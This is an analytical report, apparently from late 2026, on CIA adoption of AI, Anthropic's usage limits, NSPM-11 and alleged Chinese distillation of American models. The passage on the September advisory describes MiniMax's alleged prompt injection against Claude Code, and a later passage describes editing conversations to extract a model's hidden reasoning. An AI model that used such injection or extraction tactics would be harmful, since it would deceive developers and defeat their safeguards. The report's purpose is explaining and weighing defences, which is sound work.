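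Anthropic can reply that an elected government's right to decide what it does doesn't entitle it to any particular company's help. Amodei accepted in his public statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model that a customer doesn't. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude makes mistakes in choosing targets, refusing to sell it for autonomous weapons is similar to an aircraft maker refusing to certify a plane to fly in storms.

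The objection to mass surveillance is different, because the danger may be that the model works well. Agencies can lawfully obtain a lot of scattered information about Americans, some of it from commercial data brokers. In the past, they lacked the staff to combine it into a profile of each person. A model could do this cheaply without anyone breaking the law, which Congress wrote with human readers in mind.

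"Lawful" is also a weaker limit when the activity is secret. People whose phone records an intelligence agency has analysed will probably never know, so they can't challenge it in court as they could a police search they thought was illegal. That leaves the agency's own lawyers to decide what the law permits, and their reasoning may be classified. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and internal security functions, yet in 2022 Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich revealed that the agency had been running a bulk collection programme that involved Americans' information. The programme operated under a presidential order, outside the surveillance laws that, according to the senators, Congress and the public believed governed such collection.

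Senator Elizabeth Warren raised similar concerns about the Pentagon's May agreements. In a July 6 letter to the heads of seven companies, she argued that the Pentagon could use the technology in harmful ways as long as it could make "a plausible case" that its conduct was not unlawful (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). She also wrote that nobody could assess the safeguards without the full contracts, which neither side had released. She asked the companies whether their staff could see what the Pentagon asked the models to do, and whether they could stop a use that violated their limits.

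Warren's letter concerns the Pentagon's agreements and contains no evidence about the CIA's contracts, though Warren asks whether the agreements cover intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA. Its recipients include Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Amazon Web Services, so some of the companies that Ratcliffe courted have already accepted "any lawful use" terms from another part of the government. The CIA could reasonably ask them for the same terms, and the public would be even less likely to see the resulting agreements.

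Both sides have a point, but a company's contract is a poor way to protect the public from surveillance. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its limits, and a less scrupulous competitor can offer to drop them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, and Horowitz argue in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that Congress should set the limits in law. A law would bind every supplier and agency equally, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is one of the few restraints from outside the government, which is a reason to tolerate it even if it is not very reliable.

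### Smart risks

In June Ratcliffe said that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" as it adopted AI, because no approach is free of risk. This is true even of doing nothing, since an analyst could miss a warning in a pile of untranslated messages. But experimenting and correcting course works much better for some mistakes than for others.

Translation errors are relatively easy to correct. A linguist can check a random sample of a model's translations every week, count the errors and tell officers to stop using it for a language it handles badly. Forecasting errors are harder to correct because an analyst who misjudges a foreign leader's intentions may not find out for years, and may never know whether the fault lay with the evidence, the model or bad luck.

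Some errors also cause harm before anyone can correct them. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had used an unsuitable method to locate the agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake did not show the embassy's new address. No AI was involved, but a model that gives confident answers from an outdated database could make the same kind of error, and could do so for many targets in an afternoon.

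At the CIA, a false match between two names could make a loyal source look like a double agent. Officers might then break off contact, or leave the source without help in a dangerous city. A summary that leaves out the word "allegedly" could lead the president to take a rumour as fact. Humans make these mistakes too, so a fair test would compare analysts with and without AI on the same task. The CIA has not published such a comparison.

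CIA officials have openly acknowledged AI's weaknesses. In 2024 the agency's first chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*). A year later Raman discussed AI security with Amazon's chief security officer. *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (AWS News, 2025), a summary of their talk, lists careful oversight of AI agents among its points and says human supervision remains critical because the same request can produce different answers.

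Human supervision is also the main check that Ellis and Ratcliffe named. It works only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the sources and the authority to disagree. If AI lets an analyst produce five times as many assessments a week, she has a fifth of the time for each. The CIA could guard against this by requiring her to look at the original documents behind each key judgment, or by occasionally planting errors in drafts to see whether reviewers find them, but it has not said whether it does either.

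### The rules in late 2026

The main presidential rules are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5 and addressed to the CIA director among others. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blamed NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the government dependent on single suppliers.

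NSPM-11 tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, so Ellis's policy is now the president's as well. It also requires them to:

- test AI systems for security and reliability;
- make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval;
- avoid using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance;
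- hold the heads of agencies responsible for respecting civil liberties.

The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Commentators have generally read this as a response to Anthropic, but it is uncertain whether it would cover a company in Anthropic's position. A written restriction on surveillance does not by itself let a company switch off a model, but an official could say that it is meant to "prevent use of" the system, which the memorandum also forbids. Crowell (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned suppliers that the memorandum's principles would probably become contract requirements.

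NSPM-11 does not directly specify how much a human must do, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon was preparing to let AI initiate some actions while humans monitored them. The CIA may have lost one safeguard. A framework that accompanied NSM-25 barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned the reader. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance" and contains no such requirement.

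The memorandum called for a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex by early September, and for common testing methods and new procurement processes by early October. Because the annex will be secret, and much of the testing guidance may be too, the public may never see the rules that matter most to CIA officers. Older obligations still apply, including the Constitution, the surveillance laws and the Intelligence Community's standards for analysis, which require analysts to explain how reliable their sources are and how confident they are in their judgments.

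EPIC, a privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the article's other contributor alongside Nguyen, saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approved of making commanders and agency heads accountable, but doubted that people would trust this White House to apply the rules. His doubt has some basis in the memorandum's last section, which says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person harmed by a violation therefore could not sue under the memorandum itself.

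## The claim that adversaries steal American AI

Ratcliffe mentioned theft in one sentence of his June speech. According to his script, America's adversaries could see how technology was changing the world "as they work to steal and manipulate America's advancements for their own ends". He named no country and gave no example. He was talking about technology in general, so he may not have meant AI specifically.

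He doesn't seem to have said more on stage. Bursa, relying on AFP, quotes him as saying that adversaries are trying to "steal and manipulate America's lead", again without naming a country. The word "lead" probably comes from translating his remark into Romanian and back. FedScoop, The Record and Insurance Journal quoted other parts of the speech at length but left this line out. They would probably have included it if he had accused a particular state.

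The CIA director may well have secret evidence for the claim, but outsiders have to test it against what companies, prosecutors and other agencies have published, most of which concerns AI and China. The largest accusations are that Chinese companies trained their models on the answers of American models. Prosecutors have also charged employees of American AI companies, and officials fear that hackers will copy an entire model.

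### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at calculating with times. It asks the teacher model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The teacher replies that two hours after 14:50 is 16:50, and that another 35 minutes makes 17:25. The company saves the question and reply, then repeats this for thousands of similar questions. It can calculate the right answers itself, so it throws out wrong replies.

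The company then trains the student on this collection. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 20 percent, the training program calculates a penalty of about 1.61, the negative natural logarithm of 0.20. At 80 percent, the penalty would be about 0.22. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's token more likely. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on train journeys that were not in the collection.

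The intermediate steps are valuable because they show a student the method, which is to add the hours first and then the minutes. A student given only the answer "17:25" has to work out the method by comparing many examples. This is partly why American companies often hide part of their models' reasoning from customers.

Distilling someone else's model is usually less efficient than distilling one's own. A model's owner can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigned to every possible next token, while a customer normally gets only the text.

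The student can acquire the teacher's style and much of its skill at the kinds of task in the collection, but it may also copy the teacher's mistakes. It does not receive the teacher's weights, its internal design or the software that runs it cheaply. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, researchers have often found that a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

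Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon. This is plausible, because a company that wants better programming skills has no reason to collect the original model's refusals. But the company could add its own safeguards, so if its model lacks them, that is the company's choice.

### The companies' accusations

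On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies could not have signed up as ordinary customers.

The three companies' shares of the total differed widely. The training company AI CERTs reports that MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

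Anthropic later made a larger accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese internet company behind the Qwen models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so the accusation depends on evidence that the accounts were connected and that Alibaba was behind them. Only Anthropic has the records that would show this. AI CERTs noted that Anthropic had not released log samples from the February campaigns for independent review.

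In February, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memorandum on the subject, which Yusuf Mahmood cited when he testified to the committee in April. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, reports that OpenAI has warned against attempts to advance AI by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation". Google has also disclosed large campaigns to extract its models' abilities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

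The three American companies are unlikely to have all misread their own traffic. They can see who pays for an account and what its users ask, and a sudden surge of similar questions from thousands of new accounts is hard to explain as ordinary use. But the companies compete with those they accuse, and they benefit if the US government treats Chinese models as stolen. The Fudan scholars point out that Anthropic used its February announcement to defend American limits on chip exports to China. These interests give more reason to doubt the companies' conclusions about how much the distillation mattered than to doubt that it took place.

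### What the government has added

The White House adopted the accusation on April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies in memorandum NSTM-4 that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques that made models reveal proprietary information.

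Kratsios wrote that the government "has information" about the campaigns, but press reports on the memorandum do not mention him publishing any of it. The number of accounts he cited is similar to Anthropic's figure, so he may have been repeating the company's findings instead of confirming them independently. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded soon afterwards that the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies under attack. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

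The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published much more in a joint advisory on September 8. They named six Chinese companies and the American models each had allegedly distilled. They put the total since late 2024 at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives dates for several of the campaigns.

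| Company | Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude | The agencies' allegation in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Use of Claude and Gemini for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for Qwen |
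| StepFun | Not named | Use of Claude and GPT-5 for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The two columns do not always describe the same events. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba covers six weeks in the spring of 2026, while The Next Web dates the agencies' allegation to late 2025. If both are right, Alibaba was responsible for at least two incidents, but neither account confirms the other.

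The advisory is better evidence than NSTM-4 because it contains claims that someone could disprove. It also comes from agencies that can collect their own information in China. But the agencies have not said which findings came from that collection and which came from the American companies, so a reader can't tell whether the advisory independently supports NSTM-4 or repeats its claims in more detail.

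Ratcliffe spoke of "adversaries", which in an intelligence chief's speech normally means hostile states. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

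The Chinese state could still benefit from the campaigns without ordering them. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarises the agencies' argument that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But this would also be true of models that Chinese companies improved entirely on their own, so the argument explains why Washington cares about the campaigns but does not help to show who was responsible for them.

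Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the September allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI, The Next Web reported. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### How much Chinese laboratories depend on it

In the spring, Just Security wrote that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese laboratory. In their September advisory, the three agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI.

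The published details show which models the companies allegedly questioned and which skills they wanted, such as programming or legal work, but they do not establish whether the companies' own models depend on the distilled answers. Measuring that dependence would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results, which only the laboratories themselves could easily do.

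The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained from them. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. That would equal about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text, that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

However, a small number of good examples can have a large effect late in training, when a model is trained to use what it learned earlier. Stanford researchers made Alpaca, an early chatbot, by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate its reasoning model, R1. Judging by these figures, even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful, and the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax suggest a serious effort.

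The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training V3. They called it misleading, saying it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

But the release dates weaken the agencies' objection. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. SecureWorld's list of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for them includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out later. These later models may have helped DeepSeek update V3 and R1, but only the older models on the list, such as the GPT-4 variants, could have contributed to the original V3 or its price.

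Some evidence comes from outside the American companies and government, but it is ambiguous. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers might do that, but so might one trained on the public internet, where people had been posting such answers for two years. DeepSeek told the reviewers of a paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data contained AI-generated text. That reply does not cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did afterwards.

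The Fudan scholars argue that Washington overestimates distillation because a model's design cannot be transferred through its answers. They cite DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts and for reducing the cost of running a model. DeepSeek has published these methods, and engineers elsewhere can check that they work, so they are good evidence that Chinese laboratories do original research. They don't rule out distillation, because a laboratory could design an efficient model itself and then train it partly on Claude's answers. The scholars' figures on the popularity of Chinese models are also weak evidence against distillation, since customers choose a model for its price and quality, whatever its origin.

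Chinese laboratories have a strong motive to distil. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that researchers at one laboratory tried buying training data from Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the money. The author also thinks that China has no advantage in the general knowledge that large models need, much of which comes from the internet. American companies pay experts to write examples and correct models' answers. If a laboratory can't get such work done at home, an American model's answers may be the best alternative.

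The truth probably lies between the two governments' accounts. Several Chinese companies probably improved their models by distilling American ones on a large scale, but also made real advances in design and efficiency. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation was the core of the Chinese strategy, may be tested in practice. If it is right and American companies manage to block most distillation, Chinese models should soon fall further behind. Kratsios expects something similar. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes him as saying that companies which build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

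### Whether distillation is theft

Copying information differs from stealing a car because the owner still has the information afterward. The law protects only certain kinds of information from copying, and distillation fits badly into the usual categories.

Copyright offers the American companies little help. US law protects works with human authors, and Claude's answers largely have no human author. AI companies also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, but their terms of service forbid using the answers to train a competing model. A customer who does so has broken a contract, which can have legal consequences, but few people would call it stealing.

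The research organisation LawAI concludes that trade secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, because any legitimate user could get the same kind of answers from the model. The law protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to hide, and it forbids others to get that information by improper means. A company's weights and training methods are secret, but the company cannot easily claim that the answers it sells to the public are secret too.

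LawAI considers one precedent that might support the opposite conclusion. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim go ahead against people who had allegedly copied life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough to acquire a large part of the secret database behind them. In distillation, by contrast, a competitor can train a different model to behave like Claude but cannot reconstruct Claude's weights, even from 16 million answers.

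LawAI thought the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. LawAI wrote this before September, when the agencies alleged that DeepSeek and other companies had tried to extract such reasoning. If a court found that they had succeeded, the trade secret argument would be considerably stronger. Even then, the model's developer would have to show that the extracted text was the hidden reasoning, because a model asked to explain an answer may give a plausible account that differs from the reasoning it actually used.

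The fraudulent accounts are the clearest wrong. Someone who invents thousands of customers to get a service the seller has refused to provide is deceiving the seller, whatever happens to the answers later. On the public evidence, "obtained by deception" describes the distillation campaigns more accurately than "stole". The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate technique and object to the campaigns' scale and deliberate evasion of the companies' rules.

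The Fudan scholars see a double standard. American researchers distilled OpenAI's models to make the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna without anyone accusing them of threatening national security. The scholars also mention Cursor, an American programming tool whose makers admitted in March 2026 that they had built their new model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison with Alpaca and Vicuna is fair as to technique, but Alpaca was a small academic project, and scale is a large part of the complaint. The comparison with Cursor is weak because Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to build on. Cursor did not need false accounts to get them, though it was slow to give Moonshot credit.

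Their best example is Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. CyberScoop also notes that several American AI companies face lawsuits from artists and media organisations over their training data. This makes it awkward for those companies to describe learning from someone else's text as theft. A judge had accepted Anthropic's argument that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. By that logic, how a company gets the text is what matters, so the main issue in the distillation dispute is the use of false accounts. Anthropic's conduct does not excuse the Chinese companies, but it is a good reason to use the same word for what both did.

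### Insiders

Copying an employer's confidential files is much closer to what most people mean by stealing. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, while secretly working with two technology companies in China.

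Economic espionage is the more serious offence. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government, or someone acting for it, would benefit. They need not show that the government asked for the material or received it. Ding's conviction is therefore strong evidence that he stole American AI technology for China's benefit, but it does not prove that Chinese intelligence recruited him.

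The most recent prosecution is of a Saudi engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. In late September, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with the government. Someone had plugged it into a USB port and hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

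According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors later asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody. They wrote in a memorandum that he frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May this person wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan agreed. He allegedly wanted to stay at OpenAI until he had received his shares. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

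Some of these allegations have innocent explanations. Many governments recruit their own citizens back from Silicon Valley, and the ticket was for parental leave. The device is much harder to explain. Alfozan's lawyer said his client "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*). Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) noted on October 17 that prosecutors had not charged him with espionage. Prosecutors have since said that he could face further serious charges.

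Senior officials quickly drew broad conclusions from the case. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC on October 16 that it pointed to efforts to overtake or keep up with American leadership in AI, and he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". If the allegations are true, he is right that AI companies have to worry about more countries than China. But Saudi Arabia is a close security partner of the United States, and hardly anyone in Washington would call it an adversary. The case is therefore better evidence that foreigners try to steal American AI than that adversaries do, as Ratcliffe claimed.

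Two prosecutions are also weak evidence of how common insider theft is. Some thieves are never caught, and a company that discovers one may prefer to dismiss him quietly. But thousands of foreign engineers work for American AI companies without stealing anything, and treating them all as suspects would do harm too. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, led to several cases against scientists of Chinese origin that collapsed. Five days before Ratcliffe's speech, the House select committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage and AI. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures.

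### Stolen model weights

Security specialists most fear the theft of a model's weights. Distillation produces an imitation that is good at some tasks, while someone who copies the weights has the model itself. They can run it without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its safeguards. They also avoid the cost of the original training, which can reach billions of dollars for the largest models.

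The weights of a large AI model can fit on an ordinary portable hard drive. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights anyone may download, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and American export controls limit how many of the best ones China can buy.

No public case appears to show that a foreign state has broken into an American company and copied the weights of a frontier model. The known incidents are less serious. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. The same year, someone with access to the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked them online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

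In the Alfozan case, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The company had an interest in reassuring its customers, and it made the statement while the investigation was still going on. But a microphone in a conference room would be better suited to learning what a company plans to build and whom it is talking to than to stealing weights.

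The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. Skilled intruders try to leave no trace, and a company or agency that discovered a theft might keep it secret. Mahmood's testimony covers established forms of economic espionage, methods specific to AI, and others that the Chinese Communist Party "might employ in the future". Ratcliffe may know of successful intrusions that haven't been made public. However, American officials have published detailed accusations about distillation, and a proven theft of weights would be a far stronger argument for the policies they want. If they knew of one they could reveal without exposing their sources, they would probably have mentioned it.

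### What "manipulate" could mean

Ratcliffe said that adversaries work to "steal and manipulate" American advances "for their own ends," but he didn't explain what he meant by "manipulate." The simplest reading is that they adapt what they take. A government might train a copied model to repeat its official positions, or remove the restrictions that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Kratsios made a related argument in April, saying that distillation could remove protections meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful.

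Manipulation could also mean tricking an American model while it is running. In one small example from the September advisory, the agencies allege that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection, which means slipping misleading instructions into the text a model reads. The agencies presented this as part of a distillation campaign, so the purpose was apparently to copy the tool, not sabotage it.

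A more alarming possibility is that an adversary could secretly alter a system Americans rely on, for example by planting false information in the data a model learns from. Mahmood used a similar pair of verbs in April, when he told Congress that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were trying to "steal and subvert" American AI. Later in his speech, Ratcliffe warned that a country that fails to protect its command-and-control systems may find its "adversaries in charge", so he was at least thinking about sabotage. But he was talking about military and critical systems in general. Neither the September advisory, as reported, nor the two prosecutions include an allegation that a foreign state has tampered with an American frontier model in this way.

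## What government and companies do about the theft

Ratcliffe called the CIA one of the country's greatest safeguards against the theft of American technology. The agency is well placed to find out what foreign laboratories and governments are planning. It can do much less to stop them, because most known thefts occurred on American companies' servers or in their offices, and the law limits the CIA mostly to work abroad.

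### What the law lets the CIA do

The National Security Act of 1947 makes the CIA responsible for collecting intelligence from human sources, but gives it "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The agency therefore can't arrest a suspect or force a company to hand over its records. Under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, the CIA director coordinates spying and counterintelligence abroad, and the FBI coordinates them inside the United States. The order also bars the CIA from electronic surveillance within the country, except for a few purposes such as testing equipment.

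CIA officers may still talk to willing Americans in the United States, such as an engineer just back from a conference in Shenzhen. If the engineer suspects a colleague of copying files for a foreign company, the FBI is responsible for investigating.

The CIA could be most useful in gathering information that companies can't get themselves. Anthropic can count the questions that 25,000 suspicious accounts ask, but it can't tell from its records who ordered the campaign or how much the answers improved the finished model. A source inside a Chinese laboratory might know both. The public case against the Chinese companies is weakest on these two points.

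The president could also order covert action, for example to disrupt the resellers who supply the accounts. The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence presumably has the skills to do this. The president would have to approve the operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. There is no public evidence of such an operation.

### Who does the rest

The FBI investigates theft inside the United States and can ask a judge for a warrant. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also has a defensive side, which has included an AI Security Center since 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises civilian companies. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. The Treasury Department would run any financial sanctions.

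The September advisory on distillation, by the NSA, CISA and FBI, follows this division. The CIA is not listed as an author, though it may have supplied information without taking credit. The advisory alleges that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to notice when an American company has tampered with its answers. An American company would have trouble seeing that in its own logs, so the detail seems to have come from inside a Chinese company. It could have come from a spy, but also from an intercepted message or a former employee.

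### How a warning would travel

Suppose a CIA source in Shanghai reports that a lab has bought 20,000 accounts from a reseller and will start using them on Monday to question an American model about programming. Perhaps a dozen people know of the plan. If the American company closed exactly those accounts on Sunday night, the lab would look for the leak, and the source could go to prison.

The CIA would therefore probably release a vaguer version, which intelligence officers call a tearline. It might tell the company only that a Chinese laboratory was about to use resold accounts to ask programming questions. The company could then search for groups of new accounts that behaved this way and use its own logs to justify closing them. With less detail, it would catch fewer accounts and would probably catch them later.

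The FBI, the NSA or CISA would probably deliver the message. A company officer with a security clearance could receive more detail, but couldn't share it with the uncleared engineers who would have to do the work.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA learns of a campaign abroad | Its legal authority to collect such intelligence | That it has found a distillation campaign this way |
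| Officials clear the report for release | The use of tearlines in general | How they would handle a report about an AI company |
| Another agency or a cleared employee receives it | The government's promise to share, and the public advisory | Any private warning based on a CIA report |
| The company acts | New safeguards at Anthropic | That a government warning prompted them |

No public case includes all four steps. Officials also have considerable freedom to stay silent. A 2015 directive requires intelligence agencies to warn people at risk of being killed, seriously injured or kidnapped, but it does not cover the theft of technology.

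No public information links the Office of Corporate Partnerships to this work. Ratcliffe presented it as a way for companies to approach the CIA. If the office has contacts at Google or Amazon, it could also use them to warn the companies, but the people who sell software to the agency are usually not the people who watch for intruders. The FBI and the NSA already have their own contacts with companies, so the CIA may see no need for another channel.

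### The promises of NSTM-4

The government's promise to share information is in NSTM-4, Kratsios's memorandum of April 23. It contains four commitments.

| Commitment | Known results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell AI companies about campaigns, including the tactics and those involved | Public advisory on September 8; private warnings unknown |
| Help companies coordinate their defences | The advisory urges them to share intelligence; no antitrust guidance on distillation appears to have followed |
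| Develop best practices with industry | The advisory recommends methods of detection and defence |
| "Explore a range of measures" against those responsible | Diplomatic warnings and public accusations; no known sanctions for distillation |

The government's accusations have become more specific. The April memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026). The September advisory repeated that accusation and named five more companies.

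The advisory came 138 days after the memorandum and almost two years after the first campaigns it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their own accusations in February, so the advisory was probably more useful to them as support than as a warning.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security. The warnings matter because some of the resellers may operate in third countries, where only the local government can shut them down.

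The government has done least to punish the theft. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the memorandum and compared its promises to the ineffective measures the United States had used during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS wanted the White House to say which legal powers it would use. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China still recommended that the government share threat information and "impose costs on illicit extraction".

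### What the companies can do themselves

The companies can act without waiting for intelligence reports. Zhou describes two changes that Anthropic made in October. One, called "preserved thinking", stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had allegedly done to extract the model's reasoning. The other separates older models more strictly from newer ones.

The three agencies advise companies to watch for accounts that reach their maximum use immediately or use far more than their subscriptions would suggest. These signs also fit some honest customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

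Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 that belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest accounts would flag 32,500 accounts. Of these, 10,000, or almost a third, would be honest.

Those errors matter more because the advisory also recommends that companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, but one who gets slightly worse code may never find out why it fails. Telling customers about the changes would solve that problem but would also alert the distillers, who allegedly test for them already. Closing an account, or limiting how fast the customer can ask questions, seems fairer when the evidence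 is uncertain.

### The theft bill

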